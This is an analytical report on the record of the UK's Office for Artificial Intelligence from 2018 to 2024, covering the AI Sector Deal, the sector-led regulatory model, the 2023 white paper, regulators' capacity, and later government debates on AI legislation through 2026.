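# The UK Office for Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2024: its record and its influence on AI governance

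## What was the Office for AI, and what did it produce?

The Office for Artificial Intelligence was a small policy unit in the British civil service that led the government's work on AI from 2018 to February 2024. For most of that time it belonged to both the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). In 2023 it moved into the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and ministers retired its name a year later. Its original job was to help the AI industry grow, and it later also worked on how the UK should regulate AI.

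The Office for AI grew out of an October 2017 review of how to expand the British AI industry, by Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive. A month later the government made AI and data one of the four "Grand Challenges" in its Industrial Strategy, which were broad national goals meant to guide investment. Computer Weekly's *Government bulks up on AI personnel* reported that by early 2018 the business and digital departments, BEIS and DCMS, were recruiting a head for a joint Office. The post was at deputy director level, the lowest grade of the senior civil service, with a salary of £65,000 to £80,000.

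The Office formally began on 26 April 2018 with BEIS's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018), an agreement between government, industry and universities worth up to £0.95 billion, including up to £342 million from existing budgets. In it, ministers described the Office as a "delivery body" for the deal and for the government's wider AI strategy. Its first task was to agree an implementation plan and success measures for each part of the deal. The deal covered skills, data, investment and the uptake of AI by business and public services, with little on regulation.

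Official descriptions of the Office's job then shifted. In January 2019 the DCMS minister Margot James told MPs that it existed to encourage dialogue between departments and the wider public sector (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2019). By August 2020 the science minister Amanda Solloway (2020), writing to a Lords committee, described its role as coordinating AI policy thinking across government. In *Algorithm*, a 2021 showcase magazine from the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the staff said they oversaw the National AI Strategy.

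### A policy unit, not a regulator

The Office for AI was a policy unit, without the legal powers over people and companies that Parliament gives a regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office, which is a regulator, can investigate and fine those who break data protection law. The Office for AI's staff were civil servants who advised ministers and acted in their name, and what they wrote bound nobody until a minister or Parliament made it binding. They could draft policy, commission research, write guidance and convene meetings, but could not make rules, open an investigation, fine a company or give another department an order.

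In October 2020, Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, asked whether central government needed better mechanisms for compliance with its own AI procurement guidelines. Lorna Gratton, co-head of the Office, replied that the guidelines were new and that "it remains to be seen what level of compliance we get" (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). But she thought the Office had "added huge benefit" as a focal point, so that officials elsewhere knew where to go for advice. Although she was judging her own unit, her account fairly describes the kind of influence such a unit can have.

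At the same session, Solloway presented a grid of responsibilities that she had commissioned because she "was not quite sure where everything sat". It assigned central AI policy expertise to the Office, and government's own use of AI and data to the Government Digital Service and the Cabinet Office. Her colleague Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, thought this spread was a strength because if one department owned AI, the others would lose interest.

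In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a ministerial answer, George Freeman said the Office reported to directors in both departments and was accountable to both Secretaries of State. Sana Khareghani ran the Office day to day. The programme for Westminster eForum's *The UK's artificial intelligence sector* (2019) lists the two directors above her in November 2019 as Gila Sacks for DCMS and Rannia Leontaridi for BEIS. Gratton took over from Sacks in May 2020.

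No official headcount or budget for the Office has come to light. The nearest thing to a headcount is the Office's own list of its members in *Algorithm*, which has eighteen names. When a parliamentarian asked for the 2022–23 budget, Freeman gave no figure and said that departmental planning was still going on. In another ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Saqib Bhatti (2024) put the directorate that absorbed the Office at roughly 200 officials, but that total included the AI Safety Institute, the government's new body for testing advanced models.

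### The AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Two other bodies date from the same deal, and their work and failings are easily mistaken for the Office's.

The AI Council was a committee of outside advisers with no legal standing. Tabitha Goldstaub, an entrepreneur, chaired it, and the members listed in the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* came from DeepMind, Microsoft's research lab, Ocado, the BBC, Mastercard and several universities. Under the Sector Deal, the Council was to oversee delivery and the Office was to report to it. The Office was also the Council's secretariat, so it organised the meetings of the body that scrutinised it. The Sector Deal planned the first meeting for the second quarter of 2018, but Solloway dated the first formal meeting to 9 September 2019. In January 2021 the Council published an *AI Roadmap*, which gave ministers the Council's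 own recommendations rather than the Office's.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body with an independent advisory board, advised on the ethical use of data and AI. It reviewed algorithmic bias and online targeting, and in November 2021 it published a standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. Former board members had expected the Centre to gain a legal footing or at least some independence from ministers. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* (2023), the government instead brought it wholly under DSIT, then closed the board in September 2023 without announcing it publicly. The Centre's staff continued their work. The minister Ian Murray, in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025), put the renamed unit at about 33 full-time posts in spring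 2024, which suggests the Centre may well have been larger than the Office.

### The main outputs

- 2019: *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*. The Office produced it with the Government Digital Service, after commissioning a review of how public bodies were taking up AI. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, wrote the ethics guidance that went with it.
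- June 2020: the *Guidelines for AI procurement*, which help public bodies to buy AI systems responsibly. The Office sent an official to the World Economic Forum's centre in San Francisco to design them, and BEIS piloted them.
- 2020: founding membership of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum on the responsible use of the technology. The Office managed the relationship for the government.
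- September 2021: the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan covering investment, adoption and governance.
- July 2022: a policy paper that set out the sector-led model, in which existing regulators govern AI within their own fields and there is no single AI law or AI regulator.
- March 2023: the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, with five principles for those regulators to follow and a promise of shared central functions to support them.

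The last item, the white paper, came late. It was due within six months, by March 2022, according to the strategy's timetable as the Office for Artificial Intelligence reprinted it in *Algorithm*, but it took eighteen months. A former CDEI board member told journalists anonymously that the Office was "struggling to gain any traction with the government" and that its white papers had been "delayed and delayed and delayed". A single source from a neighbouring body is weak evidence, but the dates support the complaint about delays.

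### Did the Sector Deal deliver?

The Office's original job was the AI Sector Deal, the part of its record with the best numbers, though these need careful reading. The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal*, a delivery list ministers published in May 2021, puts its whole skills section under the words "we announced". The results are in later evaluations and ministerial answers.

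The conversion courses, master's degrees that let graduates of other subjects move into AI and data science, did best. The government provided £13.5 million, including £10 million for 1,000 scholarships aimed at under-represented groups, and wanted 2,500 graduates by spring 2023. Mellors-Bourne (2024), who evaluated the programme independently, counted more than 7,600 enrolments on 37 courses, more than 30 of them entirely new. He estimated that about 5,000 students had already graduated. Universities had awarded more than 950 of the scholarships.

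The programme had reached twice its target by the time Mellors-Bourne reported. But its larger aim was to add skilled people to the British workforce, and it is less clear how far it did so. The share of students who lived in the UK before the course fell from 56 per cent of the first year's intake to 14 per cent of the third year's. Mellors-Bourne reports that many of the overseas students found AI or data jobs in Britain, though his evidence on jobs was a survey with 265 replies, two months after the courses ended. The growth in AI courses looks well supported, but the domestic supply of AI workers probably grew a good deal less than the enrolment figure suggests.

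The industry-funded master's places did much worse. The ambition in the 2018 BEIS text was an initial cohort of 200 students a year, paid for by companies. Campbell-Jack, Lillis and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Industrial Masters in AI (IMAI) programme*, found 125 scholarships and placements over three years, some of which might have existed without the scheme. Companies had contributed about £1.3 million, a sum the evaluators could not verify, compared with the around £5 million expected in the business case. The total was low partly because nobody wrote the Office's business-case target of 200 places into the grant agreement with the Institute of Coding, the university consortium that ran the scheme. Covid also contributed. The scheme was cheap, though, at £394,000 of public money.

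The government's promise on doctorates changed between 2018 and 2019. In 2018 ministers undertook to have at least 1,000 government-supported PhD places "at any one time" by 2025. In February 2019 they announced 16 doctoral training centres, with up to £100 million behind them, to deliver 1,000 PhDs over five years. Unless other schemes made up the difference, this fell short of the original promise, because students recruited over five yearly intakes would not all be enrolled at once. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer from December 2023, Viscount Camrose (2023) stated that the centres had "created" the 1,000 PhDs and that the last cohort had started its studies. He was counting places filled, since that cohort could not yet have finished. Even that count may be slightly generous, because the government had by then promised a further 1,000 PhDs from 12 newer centres, yet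 a 2024 ministerial letter published by UK Parliament put the expected total for both waves at up to 1,900.

The first recommendation of the 2017 review was to create "data trusts", independent stewards that would let organisations share data safely. The Office helped to fund three pilots, on food waste, the illegal wildlife trade and public services in Greenwich. This work came close to failing to achieve its aim, but it produced a useful finding. The project's lawyers concluded that trust law was the wrong legal form for a data trust, as Solloway reported to the Lords, and that a company or a set of contracts would work better. The government then left the idea largely to the Open Data Institute, the non-profit that had run the pilots.

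### The end of the name, and the problem of credit

On 6 February 2024 the government published its response to the consultation on the white paper. In her written statement *Tuesday 6th February 2024*, the Science Secretary, Michelle Donelan (2024), told MPs that DSIT would "no longer maintain the branding" of a separate Office for AI because "AI has become central to the wider work of DSIT and Government". The Office's work passed to a new AI Policy Directorate in DSIT, and she announced that the department was adding staff to the directorate and to the AI Safety Institute. The CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit on the same day. Donelan's explanation is plausible, given how fast ministers' interest in AI rose during 2023, and it does not rule out the former board member's view that the Office had earlier struggled to be heard.

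The Office is hard to judge because very few people have reviewed it as an organisation. Parliamentary committees, auditors and think tanks reviewed the government's AI policy, for which many bodies were responsible. For the conversion courses, for example, the Office led on AI skills, its parent department paid, the Office for Students (the regulator of English universities) ran the competition for funding, and 28 institutions did the teaching. Even the evaluators are sometimes unsure who did what. Campbell-Jack and colleagues credit the choice of the Institute of Coding to the Office in their summary but to DCMS in the main text.

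The Office's part in the white paper is even harder to isolate. Officials prepared it, but ministers decided what it would propose, and independent regulators then had to carry it out. The ministers also changed often, with Computer Weekly counting four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state between November 2018 and September 2023. Criticism that the white paper is too weak applies first to the ministers who chose that course, and to the Office only if it gave poor advice or did its own work badly. Praise for the policy likewise belongs first to ministers. Governments rarely publish officials' advice to ministers, so outsiders can usually see what was decided on the strategy and the white paper, but seldom the Office's part in the decision.

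## Did the sector-led model succeed, and was it the Office's work?

The Office probably inherited the idea behind the sector-led model from Parliament. It was only starting work in 2018, when the House of Lords Select Committee on AI, under Lord Clement-Jones, concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". The committee thought existing regulators were best placed to judge what their own sectors needed, and the government agreed in its official response. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts et al., 2023) calls that response the government's first explicit national position on governing AI.

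For the next three years, individual regulators did most of the work on regulating AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote guidance on auditing AI systems. In 2020 it joined the competition regulator (the CMA) and the communications regulator (Ofcom) in a forum for coordinating digital regulation, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) joined a year later. The equality regulator produced no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021.

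Ministers reopened the question in September 2021 with the National AI Strategy, which the Office oversaw. The strategy said it was time to decide whether the existing approach "remains the right one", citing concerns about consistency and the limits of regulators' remits, but left the decision to a later white paper. In July 2022 the government sought comments on its proposals in a policy paper issued under the names of the Office and its parent departments. The white paper of March 2023 kept to the 2018 position and proposed no new law at first.

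What the Office's years added was a set of tools to make many regulators act consistently:

- **A definition of AI by two characteristics.** A system is adaptive if it learns from data instead of following explicit instructions, which can make its reasoning hard to explain. It is autonomous if it can make decisions without a person's intent or continuing control. Ministers wanted a definition that would survive changes in the technology.
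- **The five principles.** These are safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Each regulator was to apply them through its existing powers. The government expected to create a statutory duty to have due regard to them, but gave no date.
- **The central functions.** The government promised guidance on the principles, a register of AI risks across the economy, a search for future risks, help for companies dealing with several regulators, and work to settle which regulator was responsible for what. It said little about who would staff or pay for all this.

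Roberts and colleagues trace the five principles to a set that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, so the Office had a model to work from. The central functions look more like something devised in Britain for a British problem. They are probably the Office's most original contribution, although ministers had the final say on them.

### How the model treats a hiring tool

Software that ranks job applicants, for example, counts as AI under the white paper if it learned its ranking rules from past data and can reject people without a human decision. No regulator is responsible for hiring software as such. The ICO enforces data protection law, so it looks at how the supplier and the employer collect and use applicants' personal information. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces equality law, so it deals with tools that mark down women or ethnic minorities.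 An applicant who suspects discrimination can also take the employer to an employment tribunal.

Under the white paper, both regulators were meant to apply the same five principles, each through its own law. One of the principles, fairness, is partly a matter of data protection and partly one of equality, so the regulators could interpret it differently. On paper, the central functions existed to settle such conflicts and to spot anything neither regulator covered.

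The ICO has audited suppliers of these tools. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, a law firm's survey of regulators from early 2026, reports that many suppliers monitored their systems for accuracy and bias, though some did not test them adequately. Some tools let employers filter candidates by legally protected characteristics, or guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity without their knowledge. Some had scraped millions of profiles from job sites and social media. Several suppliers wrongly described themselves as "processors", which handle data for others, and so avoided the duties of "controllers" under data protection law. The ICO made about 300 recommendations, and the suppliers accepted all of them.

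This is a fairly good result for the sector-led model, since a regulator found serious faults and secured promises to fix them under existing law. But the suppliers had volunteered for the audits. Their confusion over processors and controllers also bears on how to divide responsibility between the companies that build an AI system and those that use it, which the white paper left open. And a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who campaigns for an AI law, raised that problem in a Lords debate in June 2026 and said such applicants had little if any redress (Hansard, 2026).

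### Trusted and pro-innovation?

Roberts and colleagues assessed government policy and mentioned the Office only in passing. They used two tests from ministers' own documents, asking whether the approach would give Britain the "most trusted and pro-innovation system of governance" for AI and let it lead the international conversation.

On the first test, their case for the model begins with the point that scrutiny should depend on how AI is used. An AI system that helps to diagnose patients needs closer scrutiny than one that plans deliveries, and a medical regulator understands the diagnostic system far better than a general AI regulator could. Regulators can also revise guidance without waiting for Parliament. The College of Policing, for example, issued national guidance on live facial recognition under existing data protection and human rights law. The EU, by contrast, was already having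 to rewrite its draft AI Act to deal with large language models. Roberts and colleagues caution that guidance protects people only as well as the law it rests on.

Devolution gave the government another reason to avoid a single law. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control areas such as health and education, while Westminster keeps data protection. To pass a law covering every use of AI, ministers would have had to rely on Westminster's own powers, get the devolved governments' consent, or break the convention against legislating in devolved areas without that consent.

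The model's best examples owe little to the Office. Roberts and colleagues single out two British innovations, the regulatory sandbox and AI assurance. In a regulatory sandbox, companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision. The FCA launched the first one in 2015, three years before the Office existed. AI assurance is a market in independent audits and checks of AI systems, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation wrote the plan for it.

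They objected to the model mainly because they doubted that ministers who were loosening regulation elsewhere would give regulators the money and powers to govern AI. They pointed to a data protection bill then before Parliament, which would have required government approval for the ICO's codes of practice, although most respondents to the consultation had opposed this. They also cited the Digital Markets Unit, which ministers had set up in 2021 to restrain the largest technology companies but had not yet given legal powers. They thought this approach would not even help innovation, because scandals would damage public trust and companies would hesitate to use AI if they were unsure of the law. They considered the model weakest for general-purpose AI, which cuts across every regulator's field.

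The Digital Markets Unit got its powers in 2024, and by June 2026 the CMA had used them to set a conduct requirement for Google. That counts against the prediction that ministers would leave regulators without new powers, at least in competition policy. On trust, the evidence favours the critics. The system was meant to be the most trusted in the world, but in the June 2026 debate Lord Clement-Jones cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, showing that 89 per cent of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. This is not a direct measure of trust, because people can want a stronger regulator and still trust the present ones.

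The model's effect on innovation is harder to judge. Lord Young, a Conservative peer who opposes new rules, said in the same debate that AI was one of the few growing parts of the economy and that Britain ranked third in the world. But Britain had strong universities and AI companies before the white paper, and nobody in that debate offered evidence that light regulation had caused either the growth or the ranking.

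### Leadership abroad and the pull of EU law

On the second test, Roberts and colleagues feared that Britain would become a "reluctant follower", mainly because of the size of the EU market. A company that sells in both markets may find it cheaper to build one product to the stricter EU standard than to make a looser version for Britain. This is known as the Brussels Effect. They expected it to be strong for high-risk AI on international platforms and for AI built into physical products. Companies could more easily treat Britain separately for simple duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

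EU law also limits what Britain can change at home. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to Britain only while the European Commission considers British data protection adequate, and its first decision after Brexit was limited to four years. Northern Ireland follows some EU product rules under the Brexit settlement, so parts of the AI Act might apply there but not in the rest of the UK. The AI assurance market also depends on foreign customers, because British demand alone is probably too small to support it.

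Britain did have some influence in the other direction. Regulators around the world copied the FCA's sandbox, and the EU put sandboxes into its draft AI Act. That is a success for the FCA's idea, but governments can run a sandbox under almost any system of regulation, and the EU included it in a comprehensive AI law. Several of the peers who described Britain as a leader in June 2026 pointed to the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), which is not part of the sector-led model.

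### Was it too early to legislate?

In 2023 Lord Clement-Jones called the government's approach "toothless exhortation". The government answered that legislating too early could stifle innovation. Clement-Jones had chaired the committee that advised against blanket regulation in 2018, but it had said only that such regulation was inappropriate "at this stage", so his criticism did not necessarily contradict its advice.

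The case for waiting to legislate is strongest when the alternative is detailed technical rules. Parliament is slow to amend laws, and a rule written for one kind of AI may fit the next kind badly, as the EU found with language models. Lord Young added in 2026 that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot afford compliance departments.

A statutory duty on regulators is a much smaller step. It would have required them to consider the five principles without writing any technical standard into law, so the argument about outdated rules barely applies. Roberts and colleagues wanted the government to legislate for the duty immediately, because they doubted that regulators with different priorities would cooperate without it. By June 2026 even Lord Harper, a member of the government that published the white paper, backed a short law giving existing regulators a duty to adopt the principles, though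 he still opposed a single AI regulator. The critics had the stronger argument on this point, and the government's caution looks excessive.

### What Labour did with the model

The Commons science committee endorsed the sectoral approach in 2024, shortly before the general election. Labour won that election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and it repeated the commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws. This threatened the sectoral model less than it might seem, because the rules would have added requirements for a handful of developers to the existing system, and the ICO and other regulators would have carried on as before.

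The government never introduced the bill. In early 2025 ministers endorsed the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which kept the existing regulators in charge. According to Bird & Bird, Labour's plan encouraged regulators to promote AI, whereas the Conservative white paper had envisaged them using their enforcement powers on it. In January 2026 the government asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling "safe AI-powered innovation". The King's Speech of May 2026 had no AI bill, and ministers instead announced a bill to let businesses test new products in sandboxes across the economy.

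Harper asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd, why Labour had dropped its promise. According to Hansard, she replied that AI has many applications and regulators understand the risks in their own sectors, so the government wanted to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". The Lords committee had said something similar eight years earlier. Her answer is a reasonable argument against having one regulator for everything, but it does not explain why the government gave up on rules for developers, whose models can carry risks before anyone uses them in a particular sector.

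By then, regulators were moving at very different speeds. The CMA had opened five merger investigations into AI partnerships since December 2023, but found that it lacked jurisdiction in four. Ofcom had fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site for failing to check users' ages. The FCA had taken no enforcement action over AI and had ruled out special rules for it. The medicines regulator was running a sandbox for AI medical devices, but no binding update to the device regulations had addressed AI.

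Pressure for an AI law grew in the autumn of 2026, after Andy Burnham became prime minister. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described existing law as "patchy and confused" and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country's approach was yet "fit for purpose", and he did not present the EU as a model. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced systems and recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

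The government's statements on further AI regulation became less consistent. *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) quoted a government spokesperson in September saying that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". A few weeks later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in the same article, thought this overstated, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material mostly risks a civil lawsuit. By 12 October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

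The government then proposed some law through a cyber security bill. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with detailed rules and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read a new clause in the same bill as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. If she is right, the clause would depart significantly from relying on existing powers, but the bill was still before Parliament at the end of November.

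No general AI law was imminent. In their reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, ministers stressed that specialist regulators would continue to have a role. Ten days later, Burnham told MPs that agreement on international principles should come before further national legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government had set no timetable for an AI bill.

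### Why the model lasted

The sector-led model has lasted a long time for a technology policy, but its survival through six prime ministers and a change of governing party is weak evidence that it worked. Ministers could keep it by doing nothing, while replacing it would have taken a bill, a new regulator and difficult talks with the devolved governments. Both parties also wanted economic growth from AI and worried that new rules would slow it.

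The model's reliance on existing regulators has lasted best, but the Office inherited it. The Office's own additions have lasted less well. Some regulators adopted the five principles, and the CMA endorsed the approach in 2024, but no government has created the statutory duty. In June 2026 Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, was still urging ministers to adopt a single set of principles "with sectoral adjustment where necessary", nearly what the white paper had offered three years earlier. The central functions were meant to provide coordination, but in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body was coordinating the regulation of AI.

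## Did the Office have the capacity and powers to make the model work?

Peers had made much the same complaint about coordination in 2020, when the Office was less than three years old. The House of Lords Liaison Committee, which follows up earlier Lords inquiries, was reviewing how far the government as a whole had acted on the 2018 report on AI. According to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), the committee credited ministers with setting up a range of advisory bodies but wanted better coordination that would "start at the top". It called for a Cabinet committee, a group of senior ministers whose decisions bind every department. The new committee's first task would be to commission a five-year AI strategy.

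Such a committee would have provided the authority over other departments that the Office lacked. In the official defence of the existing arrangement, Lorna Gratton claimed that the Office gave colleagues a focal point for advice, but a focal point helps only people who seek it out. At the same hearing, Gratton called it "slightly disappointing" that an earlier witness thought government help with buying AI was not reaching local councils, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee transcript.

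Ministers left the proposal for a Cabinet committee open. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they replied that they were considering a national AI strategy, which would look at governance, including at Cabinet committee level. The government published the strategy that September, but by May 2022 it had still not agreed to the committee.

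That month the Lords debated the report, and Lord Clement-Jones gave one of the few published verdicts on the Office itself. He praised the Office, and in particular its outgoing director, Sana Khareghani, for a strategy whose objectives were "absolutely spot on" (Hansard, 2022). He criticised the government because he could see no mechanism to make central or local government comply with its published ethics and transparency standards for public-sector algorithms. The Home Office seemed to him "still a law unto itself". He also found nothing relevant to the Office's procurement guidelines in the Procurement Bill, then before the Lords.

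Lord Parkinson, who replied for the government, said that the procurement guidelines were in use through an official marketplace for AI products. He promised an update on the strategy in a forthcoming action plan. He offered no way to enforce the public-sector standards, and he did not mention that the group the Office had set up to coordinate the strategy had closed two months earlier.

### Who was in charge of the government's own AI?

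The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) that the government disbanded the AI Strategy Delivery Group in March 2022, six months after the strategy's launch. The Office had created this cross-government group to oversee the strategy, and DSIT did not set up a new board until October 2023. The auditors also found no clear lines of accountability, no implementation plan and no measures of progress for the strategy's aim that the public sector should set an example in using AI safely and ethically. The action plan that Parkinson had promised listed activities but set no outcome measures for this aim.

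This is probably the most damaging finding on the public record about the Office, because overseeing the strategy was its job. The Office could not have forced the Home Office or anyone else to accept targets. But it did not need legal powers to draft a delivery plan or propose ways to measure success, so it should take some of the blame. It is unclear who decided to close the delivery group, or why.

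Most of the watchdog's other findings concern different bodies. It surveyed departments and other public bodies in autumn 2023 and received 87 responses:

- 37 per cent had deployed AI, typically in one or two applications, and 70 per cent were piloting or planning it.
- 21 per cent had an AI strategy, and another 61 per cent planned to write one.
- Of the 32 bodies already using AI, 24 always or usually named a person accountable for each use. Only 15 always or usually identified uses of AI at the level of the whole organisation before deployment.
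- 30 per cent had risk and quality checks that explicitly covered AI.

The Government Digital Service, and later the Central Digital and Data Office in the Cabinet Office, led on the government's own use of AI, so these numbers are weak evidence about the Office for AI. However, the auditors' interviews found that some public bodies struggled to navigate the range of guidance and did not know where to go for a definitive view. Gratton had said the Office solved this problem. By the time of the interviews, several units were publishing guidance, and any success the Office had as a focal point in 2020 had not lasted.

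The National Audit Office also found that DSIT and the Cabinet Office shared responsibility for AI in government, and that their draft plan for public-sector AI did not say which of them was responsible for it. The Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, then held its own inquiry. The inquiry's web page, UK Parliament's *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, cites the auditors' warning that unclear responsibility put value for money at risk. The committee reported in 2025, a year after the Office's name was dropped, and addressed its recommendations to DSIT. The University of Sheffield's *CMI Experts Influence Public Accounts Committee Report on AI in Government* summarises the committee's main concerns as outdated technology, poor data and a shortage of digital skills. Neither inquiry tested the sector-led model, because the auditors had expressly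 excluded the regulation of AI in the wider economy.

### What regulators could afford

The sector-led model needed regulators who understood AI. The Liaison Committee wanted the ICO to create a training course for other regulators by July 2021, and the Office to monitor uptake. Ministers passed the idea to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations. They said that a course "may" result and that regulators would report uptake to the group. The Office would sit on the group but did not get the monitoring role the committee had proposed.

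It did commission research into the problem. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, published in 2022, drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and in different fields, with comments from the working group throughout. The researchers found significant gaps in regulators' readiness to oversee other people's AI and to use AI in their own work. These gaps existed across the regulatory system, within organisations and among individuals. Many regulators were at an early stage. They lacked knowledge and money, had trouble attracting and keeping specialists, and did not coordinate enough. Interviews are a reasonable way to learn what regulators think they lack, but they may overstate the shortages because people seldom say they have enough resources.

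The researchers proposed a shared centre, the AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub. It would map risks, look for gaps between regulators' remits, train staff, build shared tools and lend experts to regulators that could not afford their own. Membership would be voluntary. The hub would belong to a politically independent institution with recognised expertise in AI and links to researchers around the world. The Alan Turing Institute, which gave this advice, fits that description well, so it had some interest in the proposal.

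The March 2023 white paper adopted several of the tasks proposed for the hub as central functions, including monitoring risks and looking for future ones. But it placed them inside government, at least at first, so regulators were promised shared support without the independence the researchers had recommended.

Funding for regulators came later still. Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024) reports that the Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked the government early in 2024 to resource sector regulators better. Days afterwards, in its response to the white paper consultation, the government announced £10 million for regulators. The Commons science committee was unimpressed. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes the committee's point that if the money were split equally among the 14 regulators the government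 had asked to publish their AI plans, each would get the equivalent of about 0.0085 per cent of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

An equal share, about £714,000, looks small even without the partly rhetorical comparison to Microsoft's sales, which no regulator needs to match. The government's Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for public services, expected to need £101 million over five years for roughly 70 staff. At that rate, £714,000 would fund two or three people for a year. Ministers had already put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models.

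The Office did fairly well here. It paid for independent research on the right question more than a year before the funding was provided. It had also received similar advice from outside government. *Regulate to innovate* (Farmer and Parker, 2021) addressed recommendations to the Office by name, including more funding for regulators and formal arrangements for sharing expertise. Officials therefore knew what regulators lacked, but they did not control the budget.

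### What a statutory duty would change

A regulator can do only what its governing laws allow, and it must put its duties under those laws ahead of ministerial guidance such as the five principles. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) warned that a regulator might have to ignore a principle that conflicted with one of its legal duties. The government acknowledged that some regulators feared they might "lack the statutory basis to consider" the principles. A statutory duty to weigh the principles when making decisions would remove that doubt, and a person affected by a decision that ignored them could ask a court to review it.

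The duty would not give regulators any new power over companies. An education regulator, for example, would have to consider whether exam-marking software was transparent, but it still could not compel the supplier to publish particular data or give it to the people who use its services. The Ada researchers also thought a regulator could satisfy a bare duty to "have regard" by stating that it had thought about the principles. They wanted regulators to report to Parliament against set targets as well, and ministers to consider giving regulators a common set of powers to demand information and audit AI systems. On its own, the duty would probably have changed regulators' strategy documents more than their enforcement.

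Some uses of AI have no obvious regulator to put under a duty. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed recruitment and employment, much of education and policing, benefits and tax administration, and unregulated businesses such as shops. In these areas people depend mainly on data protection and equality law. The institute asked the law firm AWO to work through three imagined cases in which AI harms someone.

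| Case | Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Could the person discover and prove it? | Could the person get redress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer uses AI to manage shifts | Unlikely | Low to medium chance | Some legal rights, but impractical to enforce |
| A lender analyses biometric data in a mortgage application | Medium chance | Poor chance | Good rights, with a free ombudsman |
| The benefits department uses a chatbot to advise claimants | Very unlikely | Poor chance | Some rights, with practical routes of appeal |

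The mortgage applicant has the best protection because finance has a strong regulator, the FCA. This supports the basic idea of the sector-led model. The benefits claimant is the least likely to have a regulator step in. AWO noted that AI guidance for public bodies, some of which the Office had co-written, was not binding and that nobody monitored compliance. Clement-Jones had made the same complaint the year before.

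AWO's analysis is limited because it covers only three cases and assumed that Parliament would pass a data protection bill. That bill fell at the 2024 election, although a 2025 Act relaxed some of the same rules on automated decisions. AWO also doubted that the ICO had the money, powers or information to police AI across the economy. The ICO's later audits of hiring tools suggest that it could do useful work in that field, at least where suppliers volunteered.

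Looking for such gaps would have been a natural job for the Office. At the 2020 hearing, Clement-Jones asked Gratton whether any unregulated areas were early candidates for rules. She said she had no specific thoughts and that the government relied on each sector to identify the regulation it needed. That approach cannot work where a sector has no regulator to identify the need. The white paper's planned central functions included a search for gaps, so the government had recognised the weakness by 2023.

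### Parliament's tests and the government's replies

In its interim report of August 2023, the Commons science committee called for a tightly focused AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech, but the government did not include one. In its final report, *Governance of AI* (2024), the committee accepted the sectoral approach but said that regulators' success would depend on powers, coordination and resourcing. It welcomed the government's confirmation that it would examine whether regulators needed new powers, and told the next government to prioritise finishing that work. It also warned that regulators' remits would sometimes overlap, leaving companies, consumers and the regulators themselves unsure who was responsible.

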